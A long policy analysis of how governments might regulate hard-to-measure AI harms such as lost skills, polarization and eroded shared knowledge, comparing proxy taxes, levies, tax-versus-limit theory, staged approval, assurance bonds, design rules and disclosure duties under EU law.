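A company's revenue is harder to disguise, because auditors already check it. But revenue measures what customers pay, so a hospital's contract could count for more than millions of students on free accounts. Companies could also relabel their AI income. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing whatever products a firm markets as AI, so that it could avoid the tax only by no longer advertising them as AI.

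When the harm is a lost skill, the closest measurable substitute is users' scores on tests taken without AI help. But a company charged for its users' low scores could turn away people who were likely to do badly, or train users for the test. Many students also use several chatbots, so no one can tell from their scores which one did the damage.

An ambient tax would get around that last problem by charging every developer for a fall in the national average. But developers would also pay for declines they didn't cause, such as those from a teacher shortage. Suppose chatbots do $1 billion of damage to writing skills, and unrelated changes in schools lower scores by the equivalent of another $2 billion. Each of five developers would owe the full $3 billion, or $15 billion in total. A target could lower the average payment, but payments would still vary with events no developer controls. Five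 companies could also coordinate easily, and participants in the experiments overreacted when they could coordinate.

### Work that nobody measures

A company can also lower its score on a measure by neglecting something the measure leaves out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their examples, a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't cover them.

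Suppose a developer has ten engineers working to protect users' skills. Five work on arithmetic, which the government can test, and each prevents $2 million of harm a year. The other five work on users' ability to judge evidence, which has no agreed test, and each prevents $3 million. Together the ten prevent $25 million of harm a year. The government then charges the developer for falling arithmetic scores, and the developer moves four engineers from judging evidence to arithmetic. The harm prevented in arithmetic rises from $10 million to $18 million, but the total falls to $21 million.

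In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the best reward for the measured task can therefore be weak or zero. This holds only if the tasks compete for the same effort and the company already does some of the unmeasured work without being paid for it. The tasks would not compete if the company hired four more engineers, or if one change, such as giving hints, protected both skills. And if nobody at the company is working on users' judgment, a charge for falling arithmetic scores cannot divert effort from that work.

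### Benefits that nobody counts

Charging for a measured harm can also backfire if the product has larger, unmeasured benefits to outsiders. Suppose an AI tutor's electricity use does 20 of measured damage per unit, but its students go on to help other people in ways worth 30 per unit. The correct policy is then a subsidy of 10 per unit. In the worked example, charging nothing would leave society 50 worse off than this subsidy would, while a tax of 20 would leave it 450 worse off.

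The tax of 20 is better than no tax if the uncounted effects are harmful, or if they are benefits worth less than half the measured harm. It can be better even if it is unclear whether they are benefits or harms. For example, if they are equally likely to be a benefit of 30 or a harm of 30, the average loss is 450 with the tax and 650 without it.

An opponent of the tax therefore needs a reason to expect large uncounted benefits. It is easy to argue that tutoring and medical advice have them. But people disagree about which effects on elections are benefits, so we can't use this argument to decide whether to tax those effects.

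### Proxies as alarms

A proxy too crude to set a tax may still be good enough to show that somebody should investigate. Using it this way doesn't require putting a money value on the harm or proving who caused it, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary review.

Fishery managers already work this way. They can't count the fish in an ocean, so they estimate the stock from surveys, and many fisheries have rules that lower the permitted catch as the estimate falls. For Pacific sardine, the rule closes the main US fishery when the estimated stock is below 150,000 metric tons, and officials closed it in 2015. They did not have to show whether fishing or a change in the ocean had caused the decline. Because they had agreed on the rule beforehand, they didn't have to negotiate a response while the stock was shrinking.

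River biologists use a measurable substitute for harm to prompt investigations. An index that James Karr devised in 1981 scores a stream from 12 to 60 according to the fish that live there. A low score can reveal damage that chemical tests miss, such as a brief spill or lost habitat, but it doesn't identify the cause, so inspectors have to look for it.

Hospitals could set a similar alarm for the skill measured in the colonoscopy studies. Suppose doctors working without AI find growths in 28% of procedures, and a regulator wants to know if the rate falls to 25%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of procedures needed in each period is

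n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.03² ≈ 3,400

The two products in the middle measure how much chance affects each rate, and 0.03 is the size of the fall. To detect that fall, a hospital that performs 3,000 unassisted procedures a year would need about 14 months of data from before it starts using AI and 14 months from after. Detecting a fall to 22%, about as large as the one in Poland, would take only about 800 procedures per period.

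A regulator can raise an alarm on weaker evidence than a court would want. If the regulator accepts a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm at a hospital where nothing has changed, detecting the 3-point fall takes about 1,900 procedures per period. With 40 such hospitals, each round of checks would produce about four false alarms, compared with about one under the stricter test. Both tests miss one real fall in five, and both need more procedures if doctors differ a great deal. They also work only if hospitals keep doing some procedures without AI.

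For shared knowledge, the alarm could go off when posts on public forums drop. It would have to account for earlier trends, or it would also go off for Reddit communities that were already shrinking before ChatGPT. For polarization, it could go off when people's ratings of the other party change by an unusual amount. Elections and wars also change these ratings, so that alarm would go off often.

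Companies have less reason to manipulate an alarm than a tax base, because less money depends on it. They still have some reason to do so if a review could lead to restrictions.

### Levies that pay for repair

A government can also set a levy without estimating how much harm each subscription does. It can decide what repairs it wants, work out what they cost and raise that amount from the industry. If a program to teach and test unassisted writing cost $100 million a year and 50 million people had AI subscriptions, an annual levy of $2 per subscription would pay for it.

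Pearce (2026), in *The idiot's case for taxing AI to subsidize human journalists and scientists*, proposes a levy of this kind on tokens, licenses or data-center energy. The money would fund tax credits and other subsidies for human jobs in knowledge work that AI disrupts. Pearce argues that AI changes faster than legislators can follow, so they should start with something simple. The subsidy would depend on a proxy too, since officials can count a newspaper's reporters more easily than judge what its readers learn.

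The levy could instead pay for the missing measurements. Faivre and Cen suggest that an AI tax could support auditing and incident reporting, just as fees on US tobacco companies help fund their regulator. A few million dollars a year would probably cover the tests of unassisted skill that a better-designed tax would require.

A repair levy gives a company almost no reason to make its product less harmful, because the developers of a careful AI tutor and an essay-writing tool would pay the same $2 per subscriber. The levy could vary with a product's features once researchers knew which ones caused the harm, but it would then be a proxy tax and have all the same problems.

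The amount charged also depends on politics, because it isn't tied to a measured harm. Florida's farm tax became a repair levy in 2014, when the credits ended and the rate became a flat $25 an acre for the Everglades cleanup. That raises about $11.5 million a year from 460,000 acres. *The polluter pays principle and Everglades restoration* found that political compromises had shifted a growing share of the cleanup costs to the public. Under the law as it stood in 2019, the rate falls to $20 an acre in 2027 and $10 in 2036, regardless of how much phosphorus is still in the water.

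## Rules that apply before and during release

Inspectors near the Everglades can check whether a farm follows the required runoff practices without knowing how much phosphorus left a particular field.

A rule on results limits the harm itself, such as the pollution in a river or a fall in students' unaided exam scores. A rule on design or use governs how companies build a product or how people may use it. Officials who can't measure a harm can't tell who has broken a rule on results, but they can still enforce a rule on design. For example, officials would have to test students' writing to enforce a ban on homework helpers that weaken writing skills, but they can find out in an afternoon whether a homework helper writes whole essays on request.

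An ex ante standard is a rule on design or use that a company must follow before anyone has shown harm. Researchers still have to measure the harm to know whether the standard reduces it. But they can do this in one good experiment, whereas a tax requires a measurement for each product and a lawsuit requires one for each victim.

### How the Clean Water Act changed the rule

In 1972, the United States switched from water pollution rules on results to something closer to rules on design. Under a 1965 law, states set water quality standards for rivers that crossed state lines. When a river failed to meet its standard, officials had to work out which of the factories and sewage plants along it were responsible, and how much each should cut its pollution. A Senate committee complained in 1971 that the federal procedure for stopping pollution had led to only one court case in more than two decades.

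The Clean Water Act of 1972 required a permit for every pipe that discharged into a river, with limits based on what available technology could achieve. A paper mill had to meet the limits for paper mills however clean or dirty its river was. As the Supreme Court explained in 1976, officials no longer had to work backward from a polluted river to find the source.

Most of these limits cap the amount of a pollutant, and a mill can meet them with any equipment it chooses. They are still rules on results, but an inspector can measure the result at the end of a pipe. Some pollution never passes through a pipe. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) gives the example of an open-pit mine whose waste seeps into the ground. Metering the seepage may be impossible, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the required technology.

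The economists David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro (2019) found that the share of American waters too dirty for fishing fell by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. Some kinds of pollution were already falling before the Clean Water Act, so the Act doesn't account for all of the improvement. They also found that federal grants to sewage plants under the Act cost more than the resulting rise in nearby house prices, although house prices may not capture every benefit. The Act did least about the pollution that was hardest to trace, because it left most farm runoff out of the permit system.

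### A tax or a limit?

If officials can count an activity, they can tax it or limit its quantity. Weitzman's paper compares the two options for a government that is unsure of the costs and benefits.

In the worked example from the first section, a tax of 20 and a limit of 40 units have the same effect if the government's estimates are right. But the service might turn out to be worth 10 more to every buyer than the government expected, or 10 less, with equal odds. Under the tax, sellers would sell 50 units in the first case and 30 in the second. Each is the best quantity for its case, because each unit still does 20 of damage. Under the limit, they would sell 40 in both cases, which is 10 units away from the best quantity and causes a loss of 10²/2 = 50.

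Weitzman's formula gives the same answer:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

Here Δ is how much better the tax does than the limit, on average. The other terms describe cuts in the harmful activity:

- C″ is how much more each further cut costs than the one before. In the example it is 1, because each further unit that buyers give up was worth 1 more to them.
- B″ is how much the benefit of a further cut changes from one cut to the next. It is 0 in the example because every unit does the same damage. It is negative if the first cuts prevent the most damage.
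- σ² is the variance of the government's error about the cost of cutting, meaning the average squared error. An error of 10 in either direction gives 100.

So Δ = 100 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 50, which favors the tax. The formula is exact if costs and benefits change at a steady rate, as they do here. Otherwise, it is an approximation.

The formula doesn't include uncertainty about the damage. If the damage is either 0 or 40 per unit, the government's best guess is 20. A tax of 20 and a limit of 40 units then both lead to sales of 40 units and lose 200 in either case. Uncertainty about AI's harms is therefore not by itself a reason to limit AI rather than tax it, because the same wrong guess would go into both policies.

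Other conditions do favor a limit, as the last two rows show:

| What the government doesn't know | Average loss, tax of 20 | Average loss, limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Value is 10 higher or lower; damage is always 20 per unit | 0 | 50 |
| Value is known; damage is 0 or 40 per unit | 200 | 200 |
| Value is 10 higher or lower; damage starts after unit 30 and rises by 2 with each unit | 67 | 17 |
| Value is 10 higher when damage is 30, and 10 lower when damage is 10 | 50 | 0 |

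In the third row, damage rises steeply past a certain point, so B″ is −2 and Δ is −50. The tax does badly because sales may reach 50 units, where the last unit causes damage of 40. Weitzman's example is the level of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. The tipping point in the knowledge-collapse model may be another case, but a government would need to know roughly where it is to set the limit.

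In the fourth row, the service does more damage when it is worth more to its buyers, which seems likely for some AI products. A chatbot that writes better essays than expected is worth more to students and also replaces more of their practice. Weitzman allows for this by subtracting s/C″ from Δ, where s is the covariance of the two errors, a measure of how far they move together. Here s is 10 × 10 = 100, so Δ falls from 50 to −50. *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins, 1996) argues that such a correlation can easily reverse a recommendation to use a tax, while the opposite reversal is less likely.

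If a harm builds up over time, as with greenhouse gases, the choice between a tax and a limit also depends on whether unexpected changes in the cost of reducing it are temporary or permanent. Parsons and Taschini (2011) note in *The Role of Stocks & Shocks Concepts* that temporary changes favor a tax, while permanent ones favor a limit. Lost skills may also build up over years of AI use, and improvements in AI are usually permanent.

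Unlike a tax or a limit on tokens, a rule on design can treat the tutor and the essay writer differently.

### Approval in two stages

Taxes have a further problem when developers are more optimistic than the regulator and keep their beliefs to themselves. Guerreiro and colleagues propose a form of staged release. The regulator first decides whether a product can go to everyone immediately or needs a trial with a limited number of users. After the trial, the regulator either approves the product for wider release or orders its withdrawal, depending on the results.

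In the model, the chance that a trial reveals anything useful is

(m / k)^α

where m is the number of people in the trial, k is the number needed to be sure of learning something, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is close to zero, even a tiny trial is almost certain to be informative.

The following illustration uses made-up numbers. The country has a million people, k is also a million, and α is 0.5. Each trial user causes an expected net loss to society of 10. Useful information would be worth 2 per person, or 2 million in total, because the regulator could then release the product if it looked safe. The expected gain from a trial is therefore

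2,000,000 × √(m / 1,000,000) − 10m

which is highest with 10,000 users. The information from a trial of that size is worth 200,000 on average and the harm comes to 100,000, for a net gain of 100,000.

Now suppose a tax makes the developer bear the loss of 10 per trial user. A developer who shares the regulator's beliefs will choose 10,000 users. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well and values the information at 10 per person, so it will choose 250,000. The regulator estimates that this trial would cause a net loss of 1.5 million.

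A charge of 50 per user would reduce the optimist's test to 10,000 people, but the other developer would then test on only 400. If the two types are equally common, the best single charge is about 43. The optimist then tests on about 13,300 people and the other developer on about 530, which achieves about 69% of the possible gain.

A limit of 10,000 users achieves all of this without the regulator having to find out which developer is the optimist. The optimist would like a larger trial, but the limit prevents it, and the other developer wants exactly 10,000 users anyway.

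This result shows only that an ordinary tax, with one rate for every user, fails. After the trial, a tax works as well as approval in the model, but only because it takes all the revenue from a harmful product, which effectively bans it. Guerreiro and colleagues also note that a tax with a sudden jump, such as a large subsidy for choosing exactly the right trial size, would match the approval system. Approval has the further advantage that it still works when a product could do more damage than its developer could pay for.

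The model begins with a product the developer has already designed. In a December 2023 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues let developers choose how novel their algorithm would be. Approval alone was then not enough, because developers still had a reason to build products that were too risky. Combining required testing with liability came close to the best outcome, provided that testing was cheap. A government that adopts staged approval might therefore still want liability for harms that courts can trace.

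### What a trial can miss

The best trial in the illustration includes only 1% of the users needed for certainty. The chance that a trial is informative is the square root of that share, so the regulator learns something only 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the regulator learns nothing and keeps the product off the market, even if it is harmless. A trial with 25% of the users needed for certainty would be informative half the time, but it would do far more harm than the information is worth.

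Some harms may appear only at full scale. A small trial would miss political effects that spread between friends, for the same reason that experiments on individuals do. If only 10,000 programmers stopped posting answers online, nobody would notice a gap in public knowledge.

Delayed harms are a bigger problem for the model. It assumes that the harm during the trial differs from the later harm only by a random amount that averages zero. A loss of skill that takes five years to develop doesn't fit that assumption, because a six-month trial would understate it every time.

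Staged release already exists in several industries. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms try out products on a limited number of customers. Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 financial regulators have copied it. The European Union's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model meant to reveal risks before wider release. But the project focused mainly on cybersecurity, where experts can test a model's abilities within days or weeks. Its effect on users' writing would take longer to test.

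### Wait, or release and watch?

Economists disagree about how fast governments should let a risky technology spread, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover its harms.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Time alone reveals the risk, and some industries that have adopted the technology won't be able to go back. The paper's example is secondary schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so industries should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

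They illustrate this with a technology that has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful has fallen to about 8%. The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and after almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

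In this model, a more productive technology spreads more slowly, but only when the potential damage is larger than the output of the industries concerned. The damage grows with the technology's power, while faster growth reduces the loss from a delay because more of the benefit lies in the future. When the potential damage is smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption.

Taxes can work in this model because firms and the government share the same beliefs about the risk, but the rate generally has to differ by industry. With the lower growth rate, an industry whose damage to others would equal its whole output would initially pay about 36% of that output in tax. A uniform tax can't change the order in which industries adopt the technology, and the first adopters may be those that harm others most. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider banning the riskiest uses until a fixed date.

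Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harms only by using the technology, and that a wider release makes discovery more likely. Suppose a product has a 30% chance of being harmful. A full release brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods if the product is safe and a net loss of 3 in each if it is harmful. The second period counts 90% as much as the first.

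With a 30% chance of harm, a full release loses 0.2 on average in the first period (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3), but it shows whether the product is harmful. If the government can withdraw a harmful product, the second period adds 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, for an overall gain of 0.43, so it should release the product to everyone immediately. If the government can't withdraw the product, it shouldn't release it at all. With a lower chance of harm, such as 20%, it should start an irreversible release at about 69% of full scale.

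The disagreement is therefore about whether a government could withdraw the product and whether a harm would show up without wide release. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarizes Gans's view that the costs of misinformation and disrupted education are hard to assess without real use. That is probably right for effects on a whole country, but the trial in Turkey detected lower exam scores with only about 1,000 students. Gans himself recommends more small experiments rather than a pause in AI development in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024).

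Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both ways of learning. They recommend that the regulator limit how far a developer can expand a technology by each date, and adjust the limit as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the limit at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and a developer who stays below the limit pays nothing.

The limit holds back a developer that wants to go too fast. A developer that goes slower than the limit has probably seen a warning that the regulator hasn't, and the delay benefits society too. In the model, no policy gives a better guarantee than this limit against the worst combination of the developer's motives and private information. Among the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway. But if nobody measures the harm, the regulator has little reason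 besides the passage of time to change the limit.

### Safe minimums and refundable deposits

Environmental economists have proposed two other policies for harms that are uncertain and may be permanent. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup suggested the safe minimum standard in 1952 for resources such as soil and wildlife. Under this rule, society keeps enough of a resource to avoid losing it forever, unless the cost is unacceptably high. The US Endangered Species Act similarly protects species regardless of what each is worth, but a committee of senior officials can grant exemptions.

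A regional health service could apply the same rule to the skill of finding growths without AI. Suppose it would need to perform 2,000 colonoscopies a month if its AI supplier failed, and each doctor can do 50 a month. The service would then keep at least 40 doctors in regular practice without AI. It would need to know what that practice costs, but it wouldn't have to put a price on the skill.

Nobody knows what the minimum would be for shared knowledge. People may also disagree about what cost is unacceptable, so the rule still requires some judgment about value.

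A refundable assurance bond is a deposit that a company makes before a risky activity and gets back as it shows that the feared damage hasn't happened. Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed in 1990 that the deposit equal the best estimate of the largest possible damage. American coal companies already post bonds to guarantee that they will restore mined land.

Such a bond would give an AI developer a reason to pay for research. Suppose a developer deposits $100 million, and raising the money costs it five percentage points a year more than the deposit earns. It loses $5 million for every year it waits for the refund. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on students' skills would need about 3,200 students and, at $200 per student, would cost $640,000. Liability can discourage this research, but under the bond the developer can't recover its deposit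 without the research.

The developer would also have a reason to pay for a poor study that was likely to find nothing, so the regulator would have to set the sample size in advance and choose independent researchers to run the study. Large deposits would also keep out small companies. A bond works only if there is money to back it. Several large American coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 after states had accepted the companies' own promises to pay in place of deposits.

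### Hints and practice without the tool

A school district could require AI tutors to give a hint and wait for the student to try the problem before showing a solution. This rule has better evidence behind it than most of these proposals, since hints caused no detectable loss in the Turkish trial.

This rule would be easy to enforce without testing any students. An official could send an AI tutor 1,000 homework problems and count how often it gave the full answer too early. If it did so 30 times, the true rate would be about 3%, give or take a percentage point.

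But a student who wants the answer can open another chatbot. The rule would therefore work best during supervised lessons or on computers the school controls. It would also be a bad rule for everyone else, since an experienced programmer with a broken website needs the solution, not a hint.

Rules on use can preserve a skill that people already have. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots in specific manual tasks, such as flying slowly or with unreliable airspeed readings.

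The evidence for these rules is indirect. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots in a simulator and found that recent practice predicted how precisely they flew by hand better than total experience did. This supports the idea that practice preserves the skill, but the researchers didn't randomly assign pilots to practice or test whether the rules prevent accidents. That year, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the Federal Aviation Administration was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

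Manual practice may also train the wrong skill. Margondai and colleagues report that automation mainly weakens pilots' ability to diagnose a failure, so a useful rule would make pilots practice diagnosis. The equivalent rule for doctors might require practice in spotting the AI's mistakes as well as in working without it.

If AI raises adenoma detection by 8 percentage points, a hospital that turns it off for 600 colonoscopies a year so doctors can practice without it will find adenomas in about 48 fewer patients. Doctors could instead practice on recorded procedures, much as pilots use simulators, if that turned out to preserve their ability to find adenomas unaided.

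Good design rules are harder to find for the other two harms. One candidate, the proposed cap on the accuracy of AI advice, rests on a theoretical model without experimental support. For polarization, a government could require a chatbot to give the same political answers regardless of what it has stored about a user's party. Officials could check this by asking the same questions from different accounts. But American courts might treat the rule as a restriction on speech, and no experiment has shown that it would reduce polarization.

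### Cost, outdated rules and regulators' ignorance

Rules can cost a great deal when the product is harmless. In the worked example, a harmless service is worth 1,800 more to its buyers than it costs to supply. If each unit does 60 of damage and the government does nothing, society instead loses 1,800. A ban is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 50%. A design rule that prevents all of the damage and adds 5 to the cost of each unit is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 8%, so a government needs much less evidence of harm to justify a cheap design rule than a ban.

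Requiring approval before release is usually more burdensome than a simple design rule. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients fell by more than half after a 1962 law required companies to prove that drugs worked. Other causes probably contributed, since the number also fell in countries without that law. Lawsuits can also discourage innovation. Gans cites a study that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

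Rules also go out of date. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that rulemaking can become so slow and burdensome that agencies stop updating their rules, which is especially damaging when technology changes quickly. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency set wastewater limits for steam power plants in 1982 and didn't revise them until 2015. A rule about how chatbots should give hints could be obsolete within a year.

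A legislature can reduce this problem by giving each rule an expiry date. It can also let a company use a different design if a randomized trial shows that users' skills are at least as good as with the required design. The rule would then depend on results again, but they would be measured in one trial instead of for every user.

The hardest objection is that regulators may know too little. *Law Proofing the Future* cites the argument that existing agencies lack the expertise and resources to regulate new technologies and have to turn to the industry for guidance, which helps large companies shape the rules. This objection applies to Guerreiro and colleagues' result because they measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right and the regulator is wrong, the limit on trials keeps a good product from people who would benefit.

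A regulator can choose a design rule without knowing the money value of a lost skill, but it does need to know that one design protects the skill better than another. A few trials provide some evidence of this for AI tutors, but there is none for most other AI products, so a regulator could easily require a feature that makes no difference. One way to test a rule is to introduce it in randomly chosen school districts a year before the rest, and compare students' scores that year on exams taken without AI.

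## Duties to assess risks, keep records and disclose them

A regulator that doesn't know which design protects users' skills can order companies to find out. A process duty is a legal duty to take steps such as assessing risks, keeping records or disclosing information, whatever the outcome. The main AI laws in Europe and California rely heavily on such duties.

### What the regulator has to prove

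Suppose a law requires the developer of an AI tutor to test 3,200 students without the tutor every year and publish the results. If the developer misses the deadline or tests only 40 students, the regulator can prove a violation without establishing a baseline, identifying a victim or putting a money value on the harm. But because the law requires only testing and publication, a developer that does both properly has obeyed it even if the results are terrible.

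The fine can depend on the cost of the required step instead of the size of the harm. A study of that size would cost about $640,000, as in the last section, so a developer that is certain to be fined more than that for skipping the study will carry it out. A fine can realistically be certain when the report is missing, because anyone can see that. Careless or invented data in a report might come to light only in an inspection. If the chance of an inspection is 3%, the fine would have to exceed about $21 million.

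### When planning duties suit a problem

Besides rules on results and rules on design, Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, identify a third type, management-based regulation, which targets how a firm plans. Which of the three is workable depends on how easily the government can measure the harm and on how much firms differ from each other and change over time:

| | Harm is easy to measure | Harm is hard to measure |
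|---|---|---|
| Firms are similar and stable | Rule on results or design | Rule on design |
| Firms differ or change quickly | Rule on results | Planning duty |

Meat processing is one example. US inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't detect bacteria. Plants also now differ too much for one detailed rule to suit them all. Regulations issued in 1996 require each plant to list the hazards at every stage of production and find the points where it can control them. The plant then sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and records whether it stays within the limit. Officials don't have to approve this plan in advance, but they can inspect it and the records.

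AI seems to belong in the bottom right of the table. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI products are too varied and change too fast for fixed rules to work as the main approach. Under their proposal, a developer would describe what its product is for, list the ways the product could fail or do harm, test for them, and keep monitoring and revising after release. They think this may often be the only practical option for harms that are hard to define, because it forces companies to define those harms.

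The argument depends on firms being able to learn about a harm more cheaply than the government can. A meat plant can send a sample to a laboratory and get results within days. But an AI developer can't see how well its users write when they aren't using its product, so its plan would be mostly guesses unless it included new tests.

Firms also have their own reasons to prevent some harms. Coglianese and Lazer note that a food company known for making people ill will not stay in business for long. But a chatbot company may gain from harming its users, since a student who can no longer write without the chatbot has an extra reason to keep paying for it.

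### Impact statements

The best-known process duty in American law comes from the National Environmental Policy Act, which dates from 1970. It requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a highway. Under the act, a court can stop a project because the statement is missing or inadequate, but not because the project is harmful. In 1989, the Supreme Court said that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

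Environmental impact statements have become long and slow to complete. According to the White House Council on Environmental Quality, those that agencies completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and a typical final statement ran to several hundred pages. Some of that length comes from agencies trying to mention everything to protect themselves against lawsuits.

A long environmental impact statement can still lack useful predictions. In 1987, the political scientist Paul Culhane compared 239 forecasts from 29 statements with what had happened. Few were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly right, and many were too vague to check. An AI developer could similarly write that its product "may affect critical thinking in some users", which no later evidence could contradict.

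Agencies may also leave out effects that depend on other people's decisions. In 2025, the Supreme Court heard a case about a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a Utah basin. The environmental impact statement was more than 3,600 pages long, but opponents complained that it included too little about the additional drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Court held that the agency did not have to study the effects of those separate projects, and told judges to defer to agencies on such questions. A similar limit in an AI law would exclude much of the damage to politics and shared knowledge, because that damage depends on what people do with a model's output.

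### Reporting toxic releases

Since the late 1980s, many American factories have had to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. The government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. This rule requires factories to report large releases but does not prohibit them.

Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, report that releases of listed chemicals fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995, and attribute the fall to public pressure, which concentrates on the worst polluters. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe managers who were shocked to find their companies at or near the top of the list of polluters, then set goals and began to monitor their emissions.

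It is uncertain how much of the fall the inventory caused. *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment* points out that nobody tracked these releases before the inventory existed, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. Factories also supply the figures themselves. Fung and O'Rourke report that officials inspected only about 3% of firms a year and that up to a third of firms failed to report.

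Some of the reported improvement was not real. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton found that large reported drops did not always match readings from government air monitors. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could be due to plants that had dropped below the reporting threshold, because a plant just below it appears to have cut its releases to zero.

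Even an imperfect pollution inventory lets people rank factories, because they all report in pounds. AI companies have no common unit for the skills their users lose. If each developer chose its own test, they could all publish reassuring numbers, and nobody could tell which product was worst. A useful disclosure law would therefore have to specify the test.

### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

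Some states went further and required factories to plan. Under a 1989 Massachusetts law, a firm that uses large amounts of toxic chemicals must trace how they move through its plant, write a plan for using less, and have a state-authorized planner certify it. The firm doesn't have to follow the plan, and the public can't read it.

Surprisingly, planning laws appear to have reduced pollution. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those in 14 states that adopted such laws in the 1990s with those elsewhere. Plants under planning laws cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. Later reviews put the additional cut at about 30% and report that it faded after roughly six years. Perhaps planning led managers to find savings they had never looked for, and firms then ran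 out of easy ones.

The effect of these duties seems to depend heavily on whether officials can check the results. In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a study of nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years, filing fees and penalties for not reporting changed releases only for chemicals that are easy to monitor. This is discouraging for AI, because the argument for planning duties is that they work when the government can't measure the harm. Bennear could detect an effect only because the plants already had to report their releases in pounds.

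Results in other fields are mixed. Coglianese and Crum cite a fall in foodborne illness after the food-safety planning rules. Coglianese and Nash report that British facilities with environmental management systems kept better records and trained their workers more, but had no fewer accidents than similar facilities without them. Most of the studies they review found that firms with such systems polluted less, but many of those firms had chosen to adopt a system and may have been more careful to begin with.

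*Flexible Environmental Regulation* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2012) concludes that flexible approaches can sometimes work to some degree, but leaves open whether the gains justify wider use. According to the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), systematic research is lacking on which types of rules work in which settings.

### Large platforms in the European Union

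The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They have to go through five steps:

1. Assess the risks that the service creates, every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The risks include harm to civic discourse, elections, media pluralism and mental well-being.
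2. Take reasonable measures against the risks.
3. Pay an independent auditor to check compliance every year.
4. Publish the assessment and the audit, without confidential details.
5. Give approved researchers access to internal data for studying these risks.

The European Commission supervises the largest services and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Polarization fits under civic discourse, although the act doesn't name it. Damage to shared knowledge fits partly under media pluralism and freedom of information. A platform could discuss lost skills under well-being, but nothing specifically requires it to.

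The act fits chatbots awkwardly because it was designed for services that spread or find content. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. The act suits that feature better than it suits a private conversation about a student's essay.

In December 2025, the Commission imposed the first fine under the act, charging X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers who wanted public data. The fine did not concern the quality of X's risk assessment. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scrolling could harm its users.

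### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. All these developers must document their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

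A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers using AI to distort the beliefs of large populations through persuasion or deception. It would include a propaganda campaign, but probably not a chatbot that gradually polarizes people by agreeing with them.

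Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole. Lost skills and damage to shared knowledge could qualify, but the developer is the first to judge whether they do. The Commission's AI Office receives the developer's report and can question it.

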